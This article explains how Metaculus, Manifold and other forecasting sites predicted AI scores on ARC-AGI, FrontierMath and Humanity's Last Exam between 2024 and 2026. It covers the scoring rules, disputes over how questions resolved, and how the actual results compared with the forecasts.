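# Metaculus forecasts of AI scores on ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

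## How Metaculus questions work, and what the three tests measure

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform where anyone with an account can estimate the probability of a future event or the future value of a quantity. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded it. Artificial intelligence is one of its main subjects, and in 2024 and 2025 its users forecast how well AI systems would do on three hard tests: ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles; FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a broad academic exam.

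Tests like these, usually called benchmarks, suit forecasting because they produce a number. It is easier to settle whether an AI system scored 85% than whether it is intelligent, provided everyone has agreed beforehand which version of the test counts, under what conditions, and whose report of the score to accept.

### How a question runs

Any user can propose a question, and moderators edit it before it opens. The most important part to get right is the resolution criteria, the written rules that specify which event or score settles the question, and according to which source. Metaculus likens these rules to a legal contract, and they take precedence if they conflict with the question's background section. Once the answer is known, a Metaculus administrator "resolves" the question by entering it, and the forecasters receive their scores. Forecasters receive no score if an administrator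 resolves the question as Ambiguous, because nobody can establish what happened, or annuls it, because the facts are clear but the question didn't allow for them.

While a question is open, users can change their forecasts as often as they like. Metaculus combines the forecasts into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If three people put the chance of an event at 80%, 60% and 20%, the community prediction is 60%, and if the person in the middle withdraws, it drops to 50%. With so few forecasters, one person's change of mind can shift the community prediction, and some of the AI questions had very few. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones. Nobody buys or sells anything, so Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that the site is not a prediction market.

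Metaculus shows the 25th and 75th percentiles of the combined forecast next to the median. The range between them, the middle half of the forecast, appears below in brackets after the median.

The questions take three forms. In one, the threshold question, forecasters predict when, or whether, a score will pass a fixed mark. An example is Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%*, which concerned ARC-AGI. Four forecasters had a median of 8 July 2026, with a middle half of 27 June 2025 to 5 March 2028. The question resolved to 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and six months before that range began.

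On other questions, forecasters predict the best score by a set date. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) opened on 4 December 2024. The median forecast among 15 forecasters was 65.7% (52.0% to 78.5%). These questions don't depend on a single threshold, so a forecast can be nearly right, which is hard on a yes-or-no question.

The third form of question is yes or no. On Metaculus' *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, about the American college admissions exam, 394 forecasters gave a 70% chance (62% to 80%). The range in brackets shows how much the forecasters disagree about the probability, whereas on a date or best-score question it shows how uncertain the combined forecast is about the outcome. A narrow range around 50% on a yes-or-no question therefore means the forecasters agree that yes and no are about equally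 likely.

### Scoring

Metaculus gives each forecast a baseline score, which compares it with pure ignorance. For a yes-or-no question ignorance means 50%, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a formula equivalent to this one:

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ P)

P is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0 either way, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and it does not happen, P is 0.95 and the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ 0.95), about 93. If it does happen, P is 0.05 and the score is about −332. The penalty for confident error is deliberately steep so that forecasters do best, on average, by entering the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect 28 points by entering 80%, but only 21 by entering 90%.

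Metaculus also averages the score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, so only someone who held 5% throughout would get the 93 points. Someone who entered the same forecast halfway through would get about 46. When a question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero, so a good forecast can get a low score. For example, someone who was 95% sure of an event from the first day of a year-long question, and saw it happen after three months, would get about 23 points.

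For dates and best scores, forecasters enter a whole probability curve, and the formula uses the height of that curve at the true answer:

baseline score = 100 × (ln f − ln b) / 2

Here f is the height of the forecaster's curve and b is the height of a flat curve. On Metaculus' scale, b is 1 if the answer must fall inside the question's range, and slightly less if it can fall outside. A tall, narrow peak gains many points if it is in the right place and loses many if it isn't.

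The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question, so the scores of all participants sum to zero. Metaculus reports that the community prediction has averaged a peer score of 12.9, meaning the crowd's median usually beats its average member. Metaculus also warns that scores carry little information unless they are averaged over many questions, and there are only a handful of questions about these three tests.

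### The three tests

A task in ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured grids, "before" and "after". The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if it matches the stored solution in every cell. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019, and designed it to resist memorising. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the test, has a public training set that teaches the basic concepts and hidden evaluation sets that require the solver to combine them in ways it has not seen (ARC Prize, 2025). It uses the private evaluation set to decide a prize contest and the semi-private one to test commercial models. The Metaculus questions started from the gap between humans and AI when the contest opened in June 2024. ARC Prize then put humans at 85% and the best AI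 system at 34%, according to *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024), a question on another forecasting site, Good Judgment Open.

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People averaged 60% on it, and at least two people had solved each task within two attempts, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025). The meaning of a forecast about "ARC-AGI" therefore depends heavily on the version.

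Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, in *FrontierMath*, as a collection of hundreds of new, unpublished problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had built it with more than 60 mathematicians. One sample task is to construct a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure; another is to find a prime number for which a certain sequence behaves continuously. The solver submits a definite answer rather than a proof, often a large whole number or a symbolic expression, and a script compares it with the known solution. The makers aimed for less than a 1% chance of guessing any answer without doing the mathematics. There is no human score comparable to ARC's 85%, because no one person has expertise in all the fields it covers, but specialists typically need hours or days for a problem in their own field. Timothy Gowers,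 a winner of the Fields Medal, said the problems he saw "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve".

Epoch AI tested six leading models on FrontierMath at launch. It gave them plenty of time to think and let them write and run code, but none solved more than 2% of the problems. A second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20, so until Epoch AI corrects such errors, even a perfect solver could score below 100%. OpenAI, whose models are among those tested, commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. It has access to the questions and to all the solutions except for a held-back set of 50.

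Humanity's Last Exam is broader and less uniform. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI assembled about 2,500 questions in mathematics, the natural sciences, the humanities and other fields, some with images. Every question is multiple-choice or has a short answer with one correct form, so that it can be graded automatically. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, according to the University of Sydney (2026), and the questions require graduate-level knowledge. An expert might do well on questions in their own subject and badly on nearly everything else, so here too a single human score would not mean much.

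The makers tried each question for Humanity's Last Exam on leading AI models first and threw out those that a model answered correctly. When the exam came out in early 2025, the best models scored below 10%. A test built from questions that current models fail will produce low scores at first whatever the models can do, so those scores give little evidence about how long later models would need to score well.

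### The record before 2024

Forecasters had faced this situation before with MATH, a test made up of competition problems for high-school students. When a group around Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released it in 2021, the best AI system solved 6.9% of the problems. Steinhardt then paid for forecasts of what the best scores on four benchmarks, including MATH, would be each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters competed for prize money on Hypermind, a rival platform to Metaculus.

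The forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). They also predicted too low a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, with 57% against an actual score of about 68%. Both actual scores were far out in the tail of their forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat slower than they expected on a fourth test, which measures how well image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering.

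Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which explains part of the miss. But Steinhardt had also commissioned Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, to forecast MATH for 2026 without that limit, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Luck also played some part, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better, so the exact deadline can matter a lot when a question asks for the best score to date.

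In the next round, the best score on MATH had reached 69.6% by June 2023. This time Steinhardt's forecast was slightly too high, and the Metaculus crowd's was a little higher still. On MMLU, Steinhardt's forecast was too low, and the crowd's more optimistic one was closer. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranks Metaculus and Steinhardt joint first, ahead of the AI experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with a proven record) in a separate tournament, and well ahead of Hypermind. Two benchmarks are a weak basis for a ranking, as Steinhardt acknowledges.

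A reader of that post pointed out that GPT-4 had since reached 84.3% on MATH by running code. Another reader replied that this score did not count, because a clarification from early 2022 ruled out calculators. That summer's MATH score could therefore be 70% or 84%, depending on a rule that many forecasters may never have read.

Metaculus had its own long-running question on MATH. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked for the best result by 2025, and 76 people took part. The community prediction was 0.95 and the result was 0.948. The close match is probably weak evidence of foresight, because 0.95 appears to be the crowd's closing figure, and by then forecasters could look up the score of about 95% that OpenAI's o1 model had achieved in September 2024.

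On a similar question, forecasters erred in the other direction and predicted too high a score. In *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, elifland (2022) asked about QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts, using a score that deducts points for wrong answers. The median forecast among 36 forecasters was 80.6, and the result was 69.7. Better systems may have existed without published scores. Steinhardt noted that known techniques would probably have raised the record on MMLU too, but no one had documented the result. A best-score question measures reported scores, so the record on a test that has become less popular can stay the same while models improve.

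The forecasts erred in both directions, but the largest errors were underestimates of progress. A reviewer at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy found a similar pattern in a broader set of AI forecasts, in which people had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated other measures, such as computing power and numbers of publications.

The widest check comes from Metaculus itself. Its staff members Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred reviewed every AI question that had resolved by then, partly to answer a claim that the crowd's yes-or-no forecasts were "near chance". On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. On 88 questions about dates and quantities, a comparable measure came to 0.096, against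 0.172 for a flat guess. The crowd did better than the baseline on both sets, by a much wider margin on dates and quantities. A reader pointed out the conflict of interest and asked for the data. In the same discussion, Mühlbacher said that the crowd's worst misses on dates and quantities came from overconfidence. The 152 questions covered AI laws, company funding and export bans as well as test scores, and the three researchers cautioned that a good record across such a mixture does not guarantee a good forecast on any particular question.

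## The ARC-AGI questions and OpenAI's o3, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 François Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a contest with $1 million in prize money. The largest part, the Grand Prize, was $600,000 (ARC Prize, 2025) and required a system to score at least 85% on the private set, a group of puzzles that nobody outside the organisation had seen. Forecasting questions about ARC-AGI mostly used the 85% threshold too, but did not always include the prize's other conditions.

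Those conditions require contestants to upload their systems to Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, where the systems run without internet access. That excludes models such as GPT and Claude, which run on their makers' servers. Prize winners must publish their code and methods for anyone to reuse. In 2025, each submission got only about $50 worth of computing power, double the 2024 amount. That comes to about $0.42 for each of the 120 puzzles then in the private set, although ARC Prize (2025) gave the limit in its contest rules as approximately $2.50 a puzzle.

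ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, where entrants could use the internet and spend up to $10,000 on computing but could not win the Grand Prize. In the 2024 contest, 1,430 teams took part and the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, but nobody won the Grand Prize. At first, scores on ARC-AGI-Pub stayed close to those in the contest, even though its entrants had a thousand times the computing budget (ARC Prize, 2024).

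### Two questions about 85%

Metaculus had two questions on ARC-AGI with almost the same title. The first opened on 24 July 2024, and the median forecast from four forecasters was that an AI system would reach 85% in July 2026. The second, *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), opened on 1 October 2024 and can run until 2030. Both titles use the test's original name, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Neither specifies a set of puzzles or a budget, or mentions open-source code.

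In July 2024, the four forecasters expected progress to speed up a great deal, though not within five months. Their median was two years away, which looks slow now, but language models had taken four years to go from 0% (GPT-3, in 2020) to 5% (GPT-4o, in 2024). Specialised systems built for the contest did better, but the best still scored about a third.

### What o3 scored, and what it cost

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, together with a record score on FrontierMath. ARC Prize had tested the model beforehand and published *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) the same day. The post reports two runs on the 100 puzzles of the semi-private set. In the smaller run, o3 worked through each puzzle six times and scored 75.7%. In the larger run, it did so 1,024 times, used about 172 times as much computing, and scored 87.5%.

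Chollet, who wrote the analysis, called the jump surprising. He speculated that o3 searches through many possible lines of reasoning for each puzzle, which would explain why it needed so much computing. He did not think o3 had reached human-level general intelligence, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of ARC's public training set, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it is hard to tell how much of the score came from practice with similar puzzles. But the training set is meant for such practice, and the hidden puzzles follow different rules.

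The cost of the two runs is surprisingly hard to pin down, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3 and so it had no price. ARC Prize has used the prices of other OpenAI models instead, and has changed its mind twice:

- In December 2024 it gave a cost of $6,677 for a cheap run on the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 a puzzle, and no cost at all for the expensive runs, as Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted at the time.
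- In March 2025 it switched to the price of a model called o1-pro. The cheap run on the semi-private set then came to about $200 a puzzle, or $20,000 in all. At the same price the expensive run would have cost about $3.4 million.
- In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, which brought the cheap run down to $26 a puzzle ($2,680 in all) and the expensive one to $4,560 a puzzle ($456,000 in all).

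ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle, so o3 cost more than a human on all of these estimates. But the 75.7% run was within the $10,000 limit at the first price, over it at the second and within it again at the third. A forecasting question with a cost limit could have resolved differently depending on the month someone checked the price.

o3 was still far from qualifying for the Grand Prize. ARC Prize had tested it on the semi-private set, the model ran on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI did not publish the code. The run that passed 85% cost hundreds of thousands of dollars by the lowest estimate, while a contestant in 2024 had about $25 worth of computing. That run was too expensive even for ARC-AGI-Pub, where only the 75.7% run qualified and took first place.

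Cheap systems were also getting closer to 85% by then. ARC Prize found that a large number of contest entries combined could score 81% on the private set, although no single entry had come close. So the forecasters might have underestimated the pace of progress even if OpenAI had never built o3.

### How the questions resolved

Metaculus resolved the first of its two questions to 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3. The community prediction's baseline score was only 0.4 because Metaculus averages the score over the whole period the question was scheduled to stay open, which ran to the end of 2199. The question resolved after five months, about 0.2% of that period. Over those months alone, the score works out at roughly 170 points, because even a forecast of mid-2026 is far closer to the truth than an even spread over 175 years.

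The second question stayed open. By late 2025 it had 18 forecasters, and Metaculus showed a median of 11 April 2026 (2 December 2025 to 3 June 2027). With 19 forecasters, the median was 18 June 2026. Almost a year after the o3 announcement, these forecasters evidently did not think that o3's 87.5% had settled the question, and they still expected a qualifying result to be months away.

It is unclear from the titles why the same result settled one question and not the other. The resolution criteria may have differed, the administrators may have applied similar criteria differently, or nobody may have got round to resolving the second question. With so few forecasters, the median is weak evidence of what Metaculus users as a whole believed.

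A cost limit decided one market on Manifold, a site where people trade on future events with play money. *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* covered the 400 public puzzles and had a limit of roughly $10,000. o3's cheap run on those puzzles scored 82.8%. The expensive run scored 91.5% but went far over the limit, so the market resolved No for 2024. One trader admitted to "trading too fast before reading the fine print". The market's creator had already warned that it was unclear how the limit should apply to private models with no known price.

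### ARC-AGI-2 and the 2025 contest

On 24 March 2025, three months after the o3 announcement, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 and moved the contest to it. The new test kept the coloured grids and the rule that a solver gets two attempts. But ARC Prize (2025) removed the puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules, and designed new ones around the weaknesses of reasoning models. In some, the solver has to treat a shape as a symbol with a meaning. In others, several rules interact, or the right rule depends on the context.

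The new puzzles still require no language or specialist knowledge. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, solvers need only concepts that children typically acquire before age four, such as what an object is and how to do simple whole-number arithmetic. More than 400 people tried the puzzles in controlled sessions, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* reports an average time of about 2.3 minutes per puzzle.

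AI systems scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on the original test. In December 2024, Chollet had guessed that o3 might score under 30% on the new version, even with a lot of computing. ARC Prize later estimated that it would score about 4% in its cheap configuration and at most 15% to 20% in its expensive one. The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025, a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested in December, scored 3%. The winning system from the 2024 contest also scored 3%, and language models without a reasoning stage scored 0%.

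ARC Prize kept the 85% condition for the Grand Prize and raised the prize to $700,000. From then on, "85% on ARC" could mean a score that o3 had already passed or one that no AI system was close to reaching.

Metaculus' next question, *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), avoided that ambiguity by asking for the top score on the contest's public leaderboard on 31 August 2025. It opened on 26 May and attracted 124 forecasters, many more than the two questions about an 85% score. The final median was 24.0% (22.0% to 26.7%), with a 9% chance of a score above 30%. The range was probably narrow because forecasters could watch the leaderboard until forecasting closed on 1 August, when only a month remained.

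Metaculus resolved the question on 1 September. The contest ran until November, and the team NVARC won it with 24.03%, according to ARC Prize (2025). That score is almost exactly the Metaculus median, but the match does not prove that the forecast was good, because the question was about a different number. The leaderboard showed scores on the semi-private set during the contest, whereas the final result came from the private set, and the teams had two more months to improve their systems.

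Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) had only 17 forecasters, but they did predict the final result itself, giving a 54% chance to the correct range, from 20% to just under 30%. They gave 28% to the range above it and only 1% to a score of 85% or more. They were right that the Grand Prize was out of reach. No team came within 60 percentage points of 85%, and the runner-up scored 16.53%.

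By then, commercial models, which had no such limits on computing, were well ahead of the contest entries. In December 2025 the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. The start-up Poetiq had reached 54% at about $30 a puzzle by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that Poetiq reached 75% later that month with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for less than $8 a puzzle. That score was on the public puzzles, so it is not strictly comparable.

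ARC Prize doubted some of this progress. When it tested a version of Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's numbering of colours, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or colours. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data in training. ARC Prize concluded that models were probably "overfitting" to the test, meaning that practice on the public puzzles helped them with similar hidden puzzles. It could not tell whether the companies had done this on purpose or how much it had raised the scores. This matters less to a forecaster than to a scientist, because a question about the best score resolves the same way however the model achieved that score.

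### Scores and forecasts in 2026

By autumn 2026 the leading models scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 91.3% on ARC-AGI-2 on 13 October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8% on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on 17 November. On ARC-AGI-1, five models from these three companies are tied at 98.5%, so the older version no longer separates them. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 89.0% on that version.

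Metaculus users were forecasting this rise on a question about the highest ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027. By October 2026 at the latest, 755 people had taken part, and the median forecast was 96.5% (94.4% to 98.3%). GPT-6.2's score is within that range and slightly below the median, but scores through the end of December still count.

The large turnout is probably due to a competition. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] What percent of the top 5 human average score* links to a copy of the same question labelled "ACX 2026", the name of a yearly forecasting contest for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Contestants had to enter their forecasts by 17 January but could update them afterwards, according to *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*. In January they were forecasting nearly a year ahead, and the best verified score had been 54% a few weeks earlier. Forecasting was much easier for anyone who updated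 in the autumn, so the median of 96.5% is weak evidence of what the crowd expected at the start.

The older question about 85% was still open in November 2025. Since then AI systems have passed the mark under much stricter conditions than those o3 met:

| What counts as 85% | When a system had passed it | System and score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private set, no cost limit | 20 December 2024 | o3, 87.5% |
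| ARC-AGI-2, commercial model | 13 October 2026 at the latest | Gemini 4 Argon, 91.3% |
| ARC-AGI-2, private set, under contest rules | 4 December 2026 (results announced) | Yi-Chia Chen's system, 91.25% |

The first and last rows are almost two years apart. The median forecast on the question that resolved in 2024 was 8 July 2026, which was about 18 months too late for the first reading but five months too early for the last. A forecast from four people is weak evidence, but the question's resolution alone doesn't show that they misjudged progress on every version of the task.

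The last row also concerns the Grand Prize. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. All the winning systems are open source and run offline. The amount of computing may have changed between the two contests, so better methods may not explain the whole increase.

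Under ARC Prize's 2025 rules, up to five teams that passed 85% would have shared the Grand Prize. The 2026 rules, published as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, instead offer a Grand Prize of $275,000 for the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria, and a separate bonus of $150,000 for reaching 85%. The four teams shared the bonus. Chen won the Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), and is its first winner in three contests. Chen's score would also have qualified for the Grand Prize under the older rules, but the other three teams could have claimed a share.

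Manifold's market *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* stood at 45% at some point before mid-2026, when the best published result under contest rules was still 24%.

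## The FrontierMath questions, December 2024 to 2026

The best score on FrontierMath was 2% in November 2024. Metaculus' main question on the test, about the best score by the end of 2025, opened on 4 December. Forecasters had little else to go on until 20 December, when OpenAI reported about 25% for o3. They then had to decide how far to trust OpenAI's number.

### How good was o3?

OpenAI had run the test itself and had also funded FrontierMath. Few people knew about the funding until an Epoch AI contractor complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that the contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch AI could name it as the funder. Epoch AI asked for permission before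 the November launch but got it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

OpenAI therefore had the solutions to most of the problems when it reported its score, and nobody else could check the score because Epoch AI was still preparing its held-out set of problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate but wrote that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested o3 on that set, according to The Decoder.

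Some later evidence on whether OpenAI's access inflated its scores is mildly reassuring, though it concerns a much later model than o3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those it did not. On Tier 4, a harder set of about 50 problems that Epoch AI added in summer 2025, the model solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant.

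Epoch AI published its own result for o3, about 10%, on 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released the model to the public. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* compared this with the 25% from December and concluded that o3 had done worse than OpenAI originally stated. But according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's.

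Epoch AI suggested three reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. It may have let o3 think for longer. It may also have tested o3 on the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, whereas Epoch AI used 290 from an updated version. The model had also changed between December and its release. Epoch AI's highest figure for o3 is 18.7%, well below 25%.

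Forecasters also had to consider whether OpenAI's score would count. The Metaculus question came from the AI 2025 forecasting survey, whose rules Manifold printed in full on its copy of the question. An AI system's computing could not cost more than paying a person for the same result, and the system could submit only one answer per problem.

OpenAI had not said what the 25% cost. When a trader asked how the question would resolve if it closed immediately, the organisers made a rough estimate:

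- They guessed that o3 had cost $20 a problem to reach 8%, the lower of OpenAI's two scores, and $10,000 a problem to reach 25%.
- They guessed that people would cost $200 a problem to reach 8% and $1,000 a problem to reach 25%.
- They drew a line through each pair of points, with cost on a logarithmic scale. The lines crossed at about 16%, the score above which o3 would cost more than people.

They then decided that they had probably misread a remark by an Epoch AI employee about the cost, and cut the o3 figures to $7 and $1,200. The lines now crossed at about 24%, so the survey listed o3 at that score. It is an estimate of what o3 could do for the cost of a human, not OpenAI's score rounded down. The trader's guess had been 5% to 10%.

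### Forecasts before and after o3

AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, 353 of whom answered the FrontierMath question. Respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so the sample was not representative. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

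Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 was 40%. The organisers resolved the question at 40.7%, according to Anson Ho's review of the survey, published by Epoch AI. The median was close to the result, but it combined the forecasts of two groups that were both well off.

Ho writes that the median forecast was around 30% below the outcome before the o3 announcement and around 10% too high afterwards. These must be percentage points, which makes the two medians roughly 10% and 50%. If the first had been 30% below in relative terms, it would have been about 28%, but Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) say in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that o3's 24% had already exceeded that median. So the typical early respondent expected less progress in 13 months than OpenAI announced within three weeks of the survey's opening.

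AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters before o3 and 275 after it. The early forecasts were low, which made the combined median almost exactly right. If the survey had opened a month later, its median would probably have been about 50%.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, entered predictions on 13 December, a week before the announcement. Cotra later wrote in Planned Obsolescence that they were too high for nearly every benchmark in the survey, but not for FrontierMath. Cotra still finished third overall.

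Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Of the 132 usable ranges for FrontierMath, 76.5% did contain it, close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasters. However, all 132 ranges concern the same number, so together they are only one test of the group's calibration. If the best score had been 60%, far more of the ranges would have missed it.

Ho had expected a higher score, predicting in May 2025 that the record would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and still thinks 75% was not an unreasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems are undergraduate level, half are graduate level and a quarter are research level, so one might have expected a model that could solve most graduate-level problems to score close to 75%.

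Ho gives two reasons why this went wrong. First, the levels do not separate what AI systems can solve from what they can't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without doing the full mathematics. Second, Ho, like many of the respondents, read too much into the jump from 2% to 25%. In addition, the starting figure came from OpenAI's tests and the final one from Epoch AI's, which tend to give lower scores.

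The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* had made a similar argument in early 2025. Glazer had expected o3 to "crush the IMO", the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, because it scored 25% on FrontierMath. But o3-mini, a smaller model that people could already try, scored 32% with a tool for running Python code and was not nearly good enough at olympiad problems to do that.

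### The Metaculus question during 2025

The Metaculus crowd was more optimistic than the survey's later respondents. In February 2025 its median forecast was 65.7%, and even its lower quartile, 52.0%, was well above the outcome. Manifold traders were also optimistic in a small real-money version of the question that month, giving a 38% chance to a score of 65% or more and a 21% chance to a score between 50% and 65%.

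Forecasters expected less over the next few months. In March, Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025) covered the period up to 15 May. Fourteen forecasters put the chance at 18%, and the question resolved No.

Progress then looked slow by Epoch AI's measurements. In October, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reported a best single-run score of 29%. Greg Burnham, who wrote the analysis, also asked how many problems any model had ever solved, even once. A problem that a model solves one time in 30 adds little to that model's score, but a slightly better model may solve it every time.

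Burnham ran GPT-5 on the test 32 times. It solved 29% of the problems in one run, and 46% at least once in the 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 percentage points for the first doubling to 1.5 for the last. If that pattern continued, GPT-5 would never get past 50%. Burnham also gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

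With about 95 runs of other models added, 165 of the 290 problems (57%) had been solved at least once. The models mostly solved the same problems. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web and solved 14 problems that no other model had. Burnham extrapolated all these curves and estimated that the models of the time would solve at most 70% of the problems, even with unlimited runs.

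This made the February median look very high. To score 65.7% by the end of the year, a single model would have had to solve more problems in one run than all models together had solved in well over 100 runs. The finding was more encouraging for 2026, because a model that could reliably solve the problems already solved would double the record. Epoch AI itself projected 70% in the first half of 2026.

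By late October, traders on Manifold's copy of the survey question had become pessimistic. They gave a 57% chance to a final score below 35%, and only 9% to a score between 40% and 45%, where the outcome fell. Part of the uncertainty was about whose scores would count. One trader thought companies' own results were worthless, because OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini was more than double what Epoch AI had measured. Another thought it was fine for a company to use a better scaffold and more computing, as long as the system had no access to the answers.

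The outcome of an earlier market also depended on which source was used. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved Yes on 31 January 2025, evidently because OpenAI had reported a score of 32%. In Epoch AI's measurements, no model had passed 30% even by October.

The record score then rose sharply in the second week of December. On 6 December, traders on Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* put the chance that the year's best score would stay below 40% at 45%. OpenAI then released GPT-5.2, whose score traders later quoted as about 40%, and by a week after the first reading the chance had fallen to 1%. The last recorded median on the Metaculus question, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%. This was very close to the outcome, but if the forecasters had already seen GPT-5.2's result, they had little left to predict.

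### Above 85%

A second Metaculus question, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, had 293 forecasters, far more than the first. It resolved No, with the best score less than half of what was required. Forecasters had listed three considerations on the question page. One was a recent "result of 49%", which was probably the share of problems ChatGPT Agent solved at least once in 16 runs, not a standard score. Another was the claim that the test did not allow tools, although Epoch AI's standard setup lets models run Python code.

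The third was that about 10% of the problems probably contained errors. If so, a system would need to solve about 94% of the sound problems to score 85% overall. This turned out to be the most important of the three, and the 10% estimate was far too low.

Manifold had a market on the same threshold with a deadline a year later, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* It stood at 40% in mid-November 2024 and had dropped to 29% by 16 December, four days before the o3 announcement. At some point afterwards a trader bet against it at 53%. By 24 November 2025 it was back down to 34%, so it had lost most of the gain that followed o3.

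It was still at 35% on 19 April 2026. Several apparently automated accounts that bet on No cited Burnham's analysis and wrote that current systems would hit a "fundamental wall" at around 70%. Burnham had not claimed this. The 70% was an estimate for the models of October 2025, and Burnham projected in the same article that new models would reach that score within months.

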